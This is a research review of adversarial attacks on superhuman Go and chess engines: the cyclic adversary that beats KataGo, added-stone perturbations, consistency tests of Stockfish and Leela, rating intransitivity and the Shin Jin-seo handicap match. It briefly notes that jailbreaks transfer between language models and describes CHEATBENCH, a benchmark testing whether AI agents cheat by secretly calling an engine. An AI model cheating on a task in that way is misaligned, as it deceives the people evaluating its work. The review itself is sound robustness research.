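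The similarity measure that Angell and colleagues used would be easy to try on open-source engines by comparing which of 10,000 ordinary positions each network represents as close together. KataGo's networks should resemble each other more than they resemble Leela Zero's, so if similarity predicts transfer, attacks should transfer better between KataGo networks than from KataGo to Leela Zero. This prediction may hold only loosely, because an attack trained against a 60-block KataGo network did much worse against an 18-block network that had learned from the same games. Jailbreaks also sometimes transferred between quite dissimilar language models, so a low similarity score would be little reason to think an engine safe.

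## Positions that fool several engines in Go and chess

Most of the evidence so far concerns one kind of position, the large ring of stones. Researchers have also looked for other positions that engines misjudge, in both Go and chess, usually by searching on each engine separately. If every search succeeds, the engines are all susceptible to the same general kind of mistake. This is weaker than transfer, which is tested by finding an attack on one engine and trying it on another.

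### Adding meaningless stones to a Go position

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, built a Go equivalent of the adversarial image. They took positions from real games and added one or two stones that change nothing and that a person would ignore, because they sit inside territory that already clearly belongs to one player. In one example, Black can kill a large white group with a move on the bottom edge. With two stones added at the edges of the board, KataGo at 50 visits instead saves four black stones elsewhere and lets the white group live.

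To check that the added stones really were meaningless, the researchers needed a judge, and they used KataGo's own 40-block network with 800 visits. Let $V(s)$ be the judge's estimate of the chance of winning in the original position $s$, $v(s)$ the estimate of the engine under attack, and $s'$ the position with the added stones. An attack on the engine's evaluation succeeds if

$$|V(s)-V(s')|\le 0.1,\qquad |v(s)-V(s)|\le 0.15,\qquad |v(s')-V(s')|\ge 0.5$$

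The added stones may change the judge's estimate by at most 10 percentage points. The engine must be roughly right before the stones are added and wrong by at least 50 points afterwards, or 70 in a stricter version. If two stones are added, each must also be worth no more than a pass. In an attack on the engine's choice of move, its original move must still be good after the change, and its new move must lose at least 50 percentage points, or 70 in the stricter version.

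The added stones could also mislead the judge, so Lan and colleagues had it examine the position that follows the best move from the original board and kept the higher of the two estimates.

The attack was tested on 99 games, including self-play games by AlphaGo Zero, its games against an earlier version, that version's games against human champions, and the finals of two professional tournaments. An average game offered about 600,000 altered positions, far too many for the judge to search. To meet the conditions, the engine's estimate for an altered position $s'$ had to differ from the judge's estimate $V(s')$ by at least 0.5, and $V(s')$ had to be within 0.1 of $V(s)$. The engine's estimate therefore had to differ from $V(s)$ by at least 0.4, which ruled out more than 99% of the candidates before the judge searched them. An attack on a game counted as a success if it found at least one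 position that met the conditions.

The targets were the networks of KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI, another AlphaZero-style engine, all run without search. The results below are for two stones and the strict threshold.

| Engine | Games with a wrong evaluation | Positions tried per game | Games with a losing move | Positions tried per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 94% | 44,638 | 82% | 231,895 |
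| Leela Zero | 84% | 96,134 | 93% | 36,438 |
| ELF OpenGo | 87% | 42,503 | 88% | 31,258 |
| CGI | 100% | 45 | 89% | 24,915 |

With the 50-point threshold, every success rate was between 92% and 100%.

### Why success against every engine is not transfer

Lan and colleagues ran a new search for each engine and did not report testing the positions found for one engine on the others. Their method is closer to training a separate attack against each engine than to testing the original cyclic adversary zero-shot.

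An invented example shows how far apart the two relations can be. Suppose that each engine errs on one altered position in 50,000, and that the engines' errors are independent. The chance that a game with 600,000 candidates contains at least one error is then

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^{600{,}000}\approx 0.99999$$

In almost every game against any engine, a search would find a position that fools the engine. But a position that fools one engine would transfer to another only once in 50,000 tries.

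Real engines' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because the networks have similar designs and learned from similar games. The published success rates cannot show how much the errors overlap. Running the positions found for KataGo through the other three networks would measure the transfer rate and take very little computation. David Wu's hand-made ring positions are better evidence of a shared error, because he did not need to search for different positions for each engine.

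### Playing strength and robustness

KataGo was the strongest of the four engines, winning more than 99% of its games against Leela Zero when both used 800 visits. Leela Zero was stronger than ELF OpenGo and CGI, which were about equal. Yet the added stones disrupted KataGo's evaluation more easily than Leela Zero's or ELF OpenGo's. CGI's evaluation was by far the easiest to disrupt.

The engines' resistance to being misled in their choice of move followed playing strength more closely. KataGo was the hardest to mislead, by both the number of successful attacks and the number of positions the search had to try. Lan and colleagues rank Leela Zero next, followed by ELF OpenGo and CGI. That part of the ranking is much less certain, because the search needed only slightly more positions for Leela Zero than for the other two, and the two-stone attack succeeded most often against Leela Zero.

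The difference may arise because an engine's results depend on the moves it plays. If it overestimates all its options by the same amount, it still picks the best one, and its rating does not suffer.

The attacks worked least often on the games between AlphaGo Master and human champions, in which one side was much stronger. To test whether the gap in strength was the reason, the researchers generated games between a strong version of KataGo and a weaker version with very little search. When the weaker side used only five visits, the one-stone attack on the choice of move failed in all 20 games. If one player is far ahead, few moves can lose the game, so an engine has fewer chances to go wrong.

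### What happens when KataGo searches

The tests with search covered only KataGo and the 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games, using the 50-point threshold. At 25 visits, the two-stone attack caused an evaluation error in 89% of the games and a losing move in all of them. At 50 visits, it caused an evaluation error in 58% and a losing move in 68%. Because there were only 19 games, the 95% intervals for the 50-visit results are wide, at about 33% to 80% for the evaluation and 43% to 87% for the move.

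Lan and colleagues point out that MuZero, a later DeepMind program, was already superhuman with 50 simulations per move. But for KataGo, 50 visits is less than half the lowest setting that Wang and colleagues call superhuman, and the success rates were falling quickly as the search grew. More search helps much less against the ring, since the cyclic adversary still won most of its games against KataGo at 10 million visits.

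Three amateurs, ranked from 2 kyu to 5 dan, checked 100 of the examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them, and agreed about the rest after discussion. They could see that the target's new move was wrong in every case where it had played without search, but could confirm this for only 70% of the moves it made with search, because the remaining mistakes were subtler.

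### The objection about the move history

Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network takes the recent moves as input as well as the board. If someone adds a pointless stone of KataGo's colour, the history implies that KataGo wasted its previous turn. Wang and colleagues also argue that an attacker who can dictate an opponent's move has easier ways to win, such as making the opponent resign.

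The original study gives some support to the first part of this objection. Lan and colleagues noticed that attacks on the choice of move often worked because the networks relied too heavily on the last move. In the example above, KataGo's network finds the killing move even without search if the history ends with White's last real move instead of the added stones. The researchers then averaged the network's output over two orders of the same moves, one of which put older moves last. This reduced the success rate against the network alone from 84% to 58% for the one-stone attack and from 100% to 89% for the two-stone attack.

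The odd history therefore explains some of the mistakes. It might explain more than these figures show, because the unrealistic order still accounted for half of the average. Settling this would require presenting the same boards with a plausible history throughout.

Lan and colleagues propose using these positions to test an engine's judgement. They acknowledge that an attacker could win a game with them only by steering the opponent into one, and they suggest training an agent to do this. They do not think the passing exploit had achieved it, because KataGo would have won those games under normal human scoring. The later cyclic adversary does steer KataGo into positions it misjudges, although it uses rings rather than stray stones.

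Lan and colleagues also tried the method on NoGo, a relative of Go in which captures are illegal. They used a network that had won all 1,000 of its games against a traditional search program. In 10 of 20 self-play games, they found a position where the network made a losing move that the weaker program could identify as a mistake.

### Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero

The Go engines in these tests are closely related. Chess allows a harder test because its best-known engines work quite differently from one another. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Accuracy* that Leela Chess Zero follows AlphaZero's design, whereas Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which skips any line that its earlier results show cannot affect the choice of move. Stockfish evaluates positions with a small, fast network, and until version 16.1 it could also use an evaluation function written by human experts.

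The engines differ greatly in how much they rely on evaluation and how much on search. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023), Stockfish needed about 81,000 positions per move to match Leela at 400, and about 4.1 million when it used the hand-written evaluation.

No single attack appears to beat both engines. Such an attack would be strong evidence of a weakness that does not depend on AlphaZero's design. Researchers have instead tested whether each engine is internally consistent.

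### Equivalent positions, unequal evaluations

Nobody knows the true value of most chess positions, and weaker humans cannot correct a superhuman engine. But some pairs of positions must have the same value, so if an engine evaluates them differently, at least one of its evaluations is wrong. Software testers call this kind of check metamorphic testing. Unlike Lan and colleagues' method, it does not require a stronger engine as judge.

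Fluri and colleagues used four such checks:

- If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the evaluation.
- Playing the engine's own recommended move should hardly change it either.
- Swapping the two sides' pieces and the player to move should leave the evaluation the same for the player to move.
- When there are no pawns and no castling rights, the board has no direction, so rotating or reflecting it should make no difference.

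The first three checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games, and the last used 200,000 generated positions. The engines' evaluations ranged from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, with 0 for a draw. The table shows how often two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than 0.25.

| Check | Leela Chess Zero, 400 visits | Stockfish 15.1 with its network |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 0.6% | 3.6% |
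| Recommended move | 0.2% | 5.1% |
| Forced move | 0.05% | 2.8% |
| Sides swapped | 0.01% | 4.7% |

Stockfish reports a certain win as soon as its estimate is high enough, while Leela does so only when it has found a forced checkmate. This makes Stockfish's differences larger, so the columns do not show that Leela is more consistent. The pattern within each column is more informative. Swapping the sides almost never produces inconsistent evaluations from Leela, but does so for Stockfish about as often as the other changes. Leela's consistency here may arise because AlphaZero-style networks represent the board from the side of the player to move, which makes the two versions nearly identical as inputs.

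Rotating or reflecting a board changed Leela's estimated chance of winning by up to 69 percentage points. In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. The estimate dropped to 0% after that move because it allowed White to force checkmate.

Leela fails less often when it searches more, but the improvement is slow. Raising its visits from 400 to 3,200 made recommended-move failures 3 to 6.6 times rarer, depending on the threshold. The number of failures falls roughly as a power of the number of visits, so each doubling of visits removes about 31% to 47% of them. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and recombined the boards with the largest discrepancies, found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did.

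Both engines fail all four checks, so they again share a weakness, but Fluri and colleagues report only how often each engine fails, not whether the two fail on the same boards. They tested both engines on the same positions, so the overlap should be easy to compute. If the failures in the rotation check were independent, about 43 of the 200,000 boards would fool both engines by more than 0.25. A much larger number would suggest that the same positions are difficult for both engines, though it would not show that they make the same mistake.

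### The same symptom with a different cause

*Metamorphic testing of chess engines* (Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García, 2023) reports similar tests of Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions. The engine deviated noticeably from the expected result on every relation tested. The paper concludes that its tool could identify faults in Stockfish, and also applies the tool to the engines Komodo, Houdini and Gull.

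In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025), Martin, Khelladi and colleagues reproduced the deviations but disputed their meaning. The original tests had used a search depth of only ten half-moves, and many of the positions were either random or taken from endgames or checkmate puzzles. All four titled players they interviewed considered this depth too low, and one called 30 half-moves the minimum for preparing games.

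In the replication's test of 21,000 positions from online games, searched to a depth of 20 half-moves, almost none of the mirrored pairs differed by more than 0.3 pawns. Greater depth alone does not account for this, because the share of failures in one of the checks rose with depth on the original mix of positions. A discrepancy can also appear at one depth and disappear at the next. In a position from a Magnus Carlsen game, Stockfish at depth 20 put White ahead by 0.66 pawns, but with the sides swapped it put Black, who now had White's position, ahead by 2.17. The two evaluations agreed within the usual tolerance at depths 19 and 21, and at every depth from 25 to 30. In a sample of 200 real positions, the discrepancies always disappeared beyond some depth.

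In their replication, Martin and colleagues also traced the cause. Stockfish considers legal moves in an arbitrary initial order, and transforming the board changes that order. Alpha-beta search uses the results for earlier moves to decide which later lines to skip, so a different order can produce a different evaluation at the same depth. When they forced the same order on both versions of a board, 95% of the differences on random positions at depth 10 disappeared, as did 64% of those on positions from online games. At depth 20, this completely removed only 10% and 5% of the differences, respectively, but most of the remaining differences were small. The largest came from positions where the engine had found a forced checkmate on one board but not on the other.

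Martin and colleagues call this a feature of the search, not a bug. Their explanation does not directly apply to Leela, which does not use alpha-beta search. Leela's inconsistencies are most common when it hardly searches. With one visit, 11.2% of its recommended moves changed the evaluation by more than 0.25, compared with 0.2% at 400 visits. This suggests that the network is the main source. The two engines can therefore fail the same test for unrelated reasons, and there is no reason to expect an attack built on one cause to work on the other engine.

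Language models are a more extreme example. Hu and colleagues asked six models from late 2025 to evaluate pawnless chess positions before and after rotating the board 180 degrees. Each model's two evaluations were within three pawns of each other for at most 10.6% of the pairs. Many answers described kings that were not on the board, which suggests that the models misread the text notation before evaluating the position.

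### Fortresses

Engines with different designs might also share a weakness that chess players have long known about, the fortress, in which the side with less material sets up a defence that the stronger side cannot break. A simple example is when White has only a king, a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board, and the bishop cannot control the corner where the pawn would promote. If Black's king reaches that corner, White cannot drive it out, and the game is a draw.

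An engine that counts the extra material may evaluate its position as winning. A deeper search does not easily correct this, because the stronger side can keep making safe moves without losing the extra material. The rules allow a player to claim a draw only after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, or after a position has occurred three times. Fifty moves by each side is a hundred half-moves, more than three times the depth that the titled player quoted above considered a minimum.

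Precomputed tables solve every position with up to seven pieces, including the simple example, so the difficult fortresses have more pieces, often with blocked chains of pawns. Martin and colleagues mention work on engines that specifically target fortresses and puzzles, which suggests that ordinary engines could handle these positions better.

In both a chess fortress and the cyclic attack in Go, the engine's evaluation is wrong and only a very deep search reveals the error. A fortress is less useful to an attacker because it saves a bad position by forcing a draw, whereas capturing a ring of stones wins the game. A weak player would also have to survive against a superhuman engine long enough to build a fortress.

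### No known trained adversary for a top chess engine

No one appears to have published a case of a trained adversary beating Stockfish, Leela Chess Zero or another top chess engine, or to have transferred an attack between Leela and Stockfish in either direction. The published tests also lag behind current engines, covering Stockfish only up to version 16 and leaving out Reckless, which played Stockfish in the final of the 29th Top Chess Engine Championship (see forum user goni-K26's *Stockfish vs Reckless (TCEC Season 29 Replay)*).

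The lack of an attack on chess engines is weak evidence that they are safe, because there is little sign that anyone has seriously tried to find one. The cyclic adversary took more than 2,000 GPU-days to train, and a few smaller experiments that failed would probably not have been published. Wang and colleagues write that their method could in principle work with any AlphaZero-style training program, which would make Leela the natural first target.

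Stockfish would be harder to attack this way because it has no policy output that the adversary's search could use to predict its replies. The attacker would have to run Stockfish's search each time it needed to predict a reply, or train another network to imitate Stockfish.

Such an attack may also be harder in chess. Many chess blunders have consequences within a few moves, so a deep search is likely to find them, and a player who is slightly worse can often still draw. Chess may have no close counterpart to a trap like the ring, which develops over a hundred moves while the engine still predicts that it will win. These reasons are only plausible, and people could have offered similar ones for Go before 2022.

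Wang and colleagues note that earlier adversaries of this kind beat programs in simulated robotics, but those programs were weaker than humans, and small disturbances to their movements were often enough to defeat them. In some variants of poker, researchers have used poker-specific search methods to put a lower bound on how exploitable a program is. Neither line of work tested whether an attack on one superhuman program also beats another, so Go remains the only game in which anyone has shown such transfer.

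## What one engine can show about playing strength

KataGo beats professionals but loses to a program that plays like a beginner. Both results are possible because "playing strength" covers at least three quantities, which can differ widely for the same engine.

### Three meanings of strength

Most people who call an engine strong mean that it usually wins. Let $w(\pi,\sigma)$ be the probability that player $\pi$ beats player $\sigma$ when each takes Black half the time, and let $D(\sigma)$ be the share of $\pi$'s games that it plays against $\sigma$. The average result of $\pi$ is then

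$$\bar w(\pi)=\sum_{\sigma} D(\sigma)\,w(\pi,\sigma)$$

This average depends on the usual opponents as well as on the player.

Strength can also mean resistance to the worst possible opponent:

$$w_{\min}(\pi)=\min_{\sigma} w(\pi,\sigma)$$

Two perfect players would each win half their games, so a player's exploitability on this scale is $\tfrac12-w_{\min}$. The cyclic adversary's results show that the 2022 KataGo network's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50.

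Finally, a strong player may be one whose moves are close to perfect. Let $u^*(s)$ be the number of points by which the player to move wins from position $s$ if both sides play perfectly. A move $a$ that leads to position $s_a$, with the opponent to move, costs

$$c(s,a)=u^*(s)+u^*(s_a)\ \ge\ 0$$

points. If perfect play would win by 10 and the chosen move leaves the opponent losing by only 7, then $u^*(s_a)=-7$ and the move costs 3. Nobody can compute these costs for a full-size board.

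No opponent can exploit a player whose moves never lose points. A player who does lose points can still be unexploitable, because someone who is 40 points ahead can give away 30 and still win. An engine that loses few points on average can still be exploited. If it plays 149 perfect moves and one move that loses 90 points, its average loss is only 0.6 points per move, but that one move can decide the game.

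### What the Elo formula makes of the adversary

An Elo rating summarises average results. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the formula predicts that A wins with probability

$$E_{AB}=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

Solving for the ratings turns a win rate $w$ into a gap:

$$R_A-R_B=400\,\log_{10}\frac{w}{1-w}$$

The original cyclic adversary wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo, which puts it about 620 Elo points above that engine. It wins only 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which puts it about 480 and 580 points below them, respectively. Sampling error cannot explain the difference, because even at the ends of the 95% intervals closest to a 50% win rate, the adversary is more than 550 points above KataGo and about 350 or more below each of the others.

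Adding these gaps to the engines' estimated ratings gives the adversary a different strength for each opponent. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* implies a rating of about 5,120 for the 2022 KataGo network at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues' chain of comparisons puts ELF OpenGo's final network at about 4,400.

| Opponent | Opponent's estimated rating | Adversary's gap | Rating this implies for the adversary |
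|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 4,096 visits | 5,120 | +620 | 5,740 |
| ELF OpenGo, 80,000 rollouts | 4,400 | −580 | 3,820 |
| The public on KGS | mostly amateurs | none computed | about 17 kyu, near beginner level |

Novices beat the adversary, but a rating based on its games against KataGo would put it about 1,900 points above the best human player at the time, who was rated 3,845. A rating based on its few wins against ELF OpenGo would put it about level with that player.

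No set of ratings can fit all three matchups, because rating gaps must add up to zero around any loop of players. Here they add up to 1,920, with the adversary 620 points above KataGo, KataGo 720 above ELF OpenGo, and ELF OpenGo 580 above the adversary.

A rating program would still give the adversary a single rating. Suppose the adversary plays the same number of games against KataGo and ELF OpenGo, whose ratings are held fixed. The usual fitting method would rate the adversary at about 4,770, the rating at which its predicted total wins equal its actual total. At that rating, it would be expected to win 12% of its games against KataGo and 89% against ELF OpenGo, almost the reverse of what happened.

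### Does Go become more transitive at the top?

Cycles may be possible in a game without mattering much among good players. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that this is true of most games people enjoy. They picture a game's strategies arranged by strength, with the width at each level showing how many beat one another in cycles. The shape is widest among fairly weak strategies and narrows towards both ends, like a spinning top. Near the upper tip, results depend much more on skill than on style.

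"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that very long cycles of strategies exist, by treating moves as messages. Suppose three Go programs open in the corner, on the side and in the centre, and recognise one another by these openings. If the corner program deliberately loses to the side program, the side program to the centre program and the centre program to the corner program, their results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. More generally, if each player can send $n$ bits while both can still win or lose, there are $\lfloor 2^n\rfloor$ strategies whose results against one another can follow any pattern. In noughts and crosses, $n$ is 5.58, which gives 47 strategies. In Go, the players can use half the board for messages, so $n$ is at least 1,000 and the game contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies.

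The narrow tip is a hypothesis that Czarnecki and colleagues support with data from nine games. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape in more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi (Chinese chess). It also found a cycle among saved versions of an AlphaZero-style xiangqi program.

Wang and colleagues argue against the hypothesis that Go becomes more transitive as skill rises. If it were true, results involving a player as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive, but the adversary's results are not.

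Czarnecki and colleagues use a simplified model that makes the disagreement more precise. It sorts strategies into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so all the members of a cycle must be in the same layer. Novices beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats novices. One layer must therefore contain all three, along with every professional who beats novices and loses to KataGo, which makes it far too wide to be near a narrow tip.

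The spinning-top hypothesis could still be true if KataGo is far below the tip. That is possible, because the tip is close to perfect play and nobody knows how far KataGo is from it. But then superhuman strength is no evidence that an engine is above the level where strategies beat each other in cycles, and the hypothesis gives no reason to trust the engine's rating against unusual opponents.

The xiangqi records are also a poor place to look for such opponents, because people on a games site mostly try to play well, and nobody there had spent months training to beat one player while neglecting the rest of the game. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that training a program to beat a fixed opponent can produce a very weak strategy that happens to succeed, and they mention the exploits people found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2. The cyclic adversary fits this warning well.

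### The case against a single reference engine

Suppose that a developer rates a new engine only by its games against KataGo. The argument against doing so has four premises:

1. KataGo badly misjudges some positions.
2. A few opponents can reach those positions in most games, while ordinary opponents almost never do.
3. The win rate does not show which kind of opponent the new engine is.
4. Engines built like KataGo tend to misjudge the same positions.

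A high win rate against KataGo may therefore come from good play or from one trick. If the new engine plays well but shares KataGo's weakness, games between the two will not reveal it, because neither plays to exploit it.

There is strong evidence that KataGo and similar engines make the same mistake with large rings, although no published test appears to cover KataGo's 2026 networks. Ordinary opponents hardly ever exploit this mistake, because doing so takes long training or careful study of the attack.

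Looking at the games is an easy way to partly address the problem with win rates. An engine that trails for 200 moves in nearly every game and then wins by capturing one huge group is evidently relying on an exploit. But this check requires someone who understands Go to read the records, and large rating lists use only results.

Defenders can reply that ratings predict ordinary games well, because large rings are too rare in normal play to affect a rating much.

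This reply is right about average results, but it does not apply to the other two meanings of strength. For example, Tseng and colleagues estimate that the final victim from the nine rounds of adversarial training has a rating of 5,017 with 4,096 visits, more than 1,100 points above the best human on record. The ninth adversary still beats it in most games at that setting.

Even for average results, the reply holds only if nobody optimises against the reference engine. A developer who keeps whichever version scores best against KataGo selects for anything that beats KataGo, including tricks. The cyclic adversary came from a stronger form of this selection. Milder selection will seldom produce anything so extreme, but it can still raise an engine's score against KataGo without raising it against other opponents.

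### Why several similar engines add little

The obvious precaution is to consult more than one engine. Suppose that each of three engines misjudges 1% of positions. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong about the same position with probability

$$0.01^3=0.000001$$

or once in a million. If they make exactly the same errors, all three are wrong once in a hundred.

Real engines fall somewhere between. Let $p$ be each engine's error rate, $c$ the share of its errors that come from a cause common to all of them, and $q$ the chance of an error from an engine's own separate causes. For $k$ engines,

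$$P(\text{all wrong})=cp+(1-cp)\,q^k$$

With $p=0.01$ and half of the errors shared, the result is about one in 200, or 5,000 times the figure for independent errors. Adding more engines of the same kind barely lowers the result, because it reduces only the second term, which is already tiny.

Averaging the engines' evaluations runs into the same limit. If the errors of any two engines have correlation $\rho$, an average over $k$ of them is only as accurate as an average over

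$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent engines. With a correlation of 0.5, three engines count as 1.5 and ten as 1.8, and no number of them ever counts as more than two.

Nobody appears to have measured $c$ or $\rho$ for Go engines across ordinary positions. Both are probably high for large rings, since KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo all misjudged them. These four engines would wrongly agree that a doomed ring was safe. A tournament between them would probably also produce an orderly ranking without revealing the flaw.

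### A transformer engine rated by KataGo

Tseng and colleagues' transformer engine had no existing rating, so they estimated one, mainly by playing it against four KataGo networks at various levels of search and fitting a statistical model to the results. At 32,768 visits, the engine was 1,125 points above the 2022 network without search. That network's estimated rating was 2,738, which put the transformer engine at 3,863, just below the human record of 3,877. At 65,536 visits, its rating was 3,974.

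All of these ratings depend on the estimate for KataGo without search, which depends on ELF OpenGo's games against professionals. A 100-point error at the start of this chain would shift every later rating by 100 points.

The researchers also tested the engine against opponents outside the chain. It played 1,000 ranked games on the KGS server, mostly against people who received one to six handicap stones, and rose to ninth place. This version split its search across 64 threads to play faster, which the researchers estimate lowered its rating to 3,848. The KGS result is consistent with a rating near 3,848, but it is not a close test because top professionals rarely play on KGS.

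The researchers then paid two professionals to play the engine. It beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan, by 12 points, and split two games with Ryan Li, a 4-dan. In the loss, Li began the flying dagger opening at move 8. According to the commentary on *Vision transformer*, which relies on KataGo's analysis, the engine made its first substantial mistake at move 34, when it should have captured a single stone. Moves 36 and 38 were also mistakes. Li never lost the lead, and the engine resigned after 209 moves. In the rematch, Li agreed to avoid this opening, and the engine won by 4 points.

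Two wins in three games provide almost no information about the rating, since the 95% interval for the true win rate runs from 9% to 99%. But one of those games exposed a specific weakness that the rating had not. An opponent who knew about it could aim for the same opening again, although the engine could sometimes avoid it. The engine also lost 2.5% of its games against the original cyclic adversary, and those losses exposed another weakness.

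KataGo's evaluation of Li's opening was probably reliable, because it had trained on hand-made positions from the flying dagger. It may be less reliable on patterns where its developers have not yet corrected its mistakes.

### Shin Jin-seo's handicap match

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul with a two-stone handicap in each game, worth about 18 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) calls it the first official series win by a human over KataGo under the match's conditions.

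According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다*, Shin had five hours per game and then a single 30-second overtime period. The Go platform Tygem ran KataGo on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, with 20 seconds per move. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that KataGo could consider 26,000 variations in that time. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) adds that KataGo could not calculate while Shin was thinking.

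IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that Shin resigned the first game on July 17 after a serious mistake in the lower right corner, won the second by 4.5 points on July 19, and won the third by 11.5 points on July 21.

The reports describe a plan to protect the initial lead by taking territory and keeping the game simple, although Shin started one large fight in the second game. None of them mentions a captured ring. The margins are also evidence against one, because the cyclic adversary usually wins by more than 80 points.

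The flying dagger appeared in this match too. Yangcheng Evening News writes that Shin chose it in the second game because such a long, fixed sequence uses up a large part of the board and leaves KataGo less room to catch up. Korea JoongAng Daily instead reports that KataGo started the sequence, but agrees that Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without a mistake and that it settled a quarter of the board. The opening had exposed a gap in what the transformer engine had learned, but KataGo knows the opening, so in this match it served to shorten the game.

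Many people found the result surprising because KataGo's rating is so much higher than any human's. At 4,096 visits, the 2022 network is about 1,250 Elo points above the human record, so the best human would be expected to win about one even game in 1,300. But Elo measures how often a player wins and a handicap measures by how much, so a huge gap in Elo is compatible with a modest gap in points on the board. Suppose, for illustration, that Shin would lose even games by 18 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6. Shin would then win about one even game in 740, but half of all games with an 18-point head start.

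Three games are too few to establish the true handicap, and Shin was not confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. Before this match, KataGo had dominated professionals at that handicap, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun, and had often won when giving three or four stones.

The handicap format also tests an unusual skill, catching up from far behind. Shin said KataGo "doesn't take desperate risks" when it is losing. Training against copies of itself gives an engine little reward for setting traps that only a human would fall into, so it may be worse at handicap games than its play in even games suggests. In Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨*, Shin also said that protecting a lead would hardly work in an even game, and that winning one would require returning to a more aggressive style.

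Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat an earlier KataGo bot after giving it nine stones, while Shin, the best player in the world, needed to receive two from a newer version. If results against KataGo measured human strength, Pelrine would be about eleven stones stronger than Shin. The two versions differ, and the newer one has probably trained on many rings, but even a much smaller gap would wrongly rank Pelrine above Shin.

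### Engines as judges

People use engines to judge moves at least as often as they use them as opponents. A common method scores each move by how much it lowers the engine's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If $\hat V(s)$ is that estimate for the player who is about to move in position $s$, and $\hat V(s')$ the estimate for the same player after the move, the judged cost is

$$\hat c=\hat V(s)-\hat V(s')$$

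An engine's estimates can measure playing strength only where they are right. Suppose KataGo analyzes one of its own losses to the cyclic adversary, using the same amount of search as in the game. It rates the move that leaves its ring of stones undefended as harmless, because that is the move it chose. It rates the adversary's slow preparation as a series of poor moves by a player in a lost position. Its estimate of its own position drops sharply only around the capture, so the analysis places the mistake at a move played after the game could no longer be saved.

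More search can correct some of these verdicts, but in the hardest test positions even a billion visits were not enough.

An engine's estimate can also mislead even when the engine judges the position correctly. The match reports put Shin's chance of winning at 99% at the start, yet KataGo had won most such handicap games against professionals. An engine trained by self-play estimates how the game would go if players like itself continued it. That estimate is a poor guide to a human's chances against KataGo, and Shin lost the first game even though his estimated chance of winning had passed 99%.

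The effect of an engine's errors depends on what researchers conclude from its evaluations. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) built a model that predicts the moves of strong human chess players. A network trained on human games proposes 16 candidate moves, Stockfish evaluates them, and a small model combines the network's output with Stockfish's. In fast games by players rated above 3,000, this raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 60.1% to 66.1%.

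Errors by Stockfish could make these predictions worse, but could not easily make bad predictions look good, because the predictions are tested against the moves people played. Carlson also repeated the work with Leela Chess Zero, chosen because it searches and evaluates differently, and found similar gains. In Go, KataGo supplied the evaluations.

Other projects need only a large gap in strength. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CHEATBENCH*, test whether AI agents cheat.

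In its board-game tasks, an agent has to win a chess or Go game against another model from a favourable position, and is given a clue that leads to a strong engine. Calling the engine counts as cheating. This design works as long as the engine plays much better than the agents, so a rare flaw such as the misjudged ring hardly matters.

Two groups rely more heavily on KataGo. Tseng and colleagues use it for ratings, and Lan and colleagues use it to judge altered positions. Both groups also had people check some of the results.

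### Engines from different families

A second engine helps most when its mistakes have different causes. In chess, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero are a good pair because they search differently and fail consistency tests for partly different reasons. If both rate a move highly, their agreement is better evidence than agreement between two versions of the same engine.

Go has no pair of top-level engines with sufficiently different designs. The superhuman open-source engines all follow AlphaZero's basic method, and the closed Chinese engines probably do too. Replacing the convolutional network with a transformer did not remove the mistake these engines share. Older Go programs without neural networks are different enough, but they are too weak to evaluate superhuman play in general. They could still help with narrow questions, such as whether one group can capture another.

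### Trained adversaries

Only an opponent that looks for weaknesses can reveal much about an engine's worst-case play, but failing to train a successful adversary is weak evidence that the engine has no weaknesses. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days and then improved abruptly, so a team with less compute might have stopped before then and declared KataGo safe.

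Tseng and colleagues propose measuring how much computation a successful attack needs. They define an engine's training-compute robustness at level $p$ as the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins at least a share $1-p$ of games while using no more computation per move than the engine. At the 50% level, this cannot exceed the computation used to train the engine, because a copy of the engine would win half the games. Any actual attack gives only an upper limit, because another attack may need less computation.

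They also suggest checking how quickly extra search helps. An engine that corrects its mistakes efficiently should need no more extra visits to beat an adversary than to beat a copy of itself limited to a fixed number of visits. None of their defended engines met this standard against the strongest adversaries.

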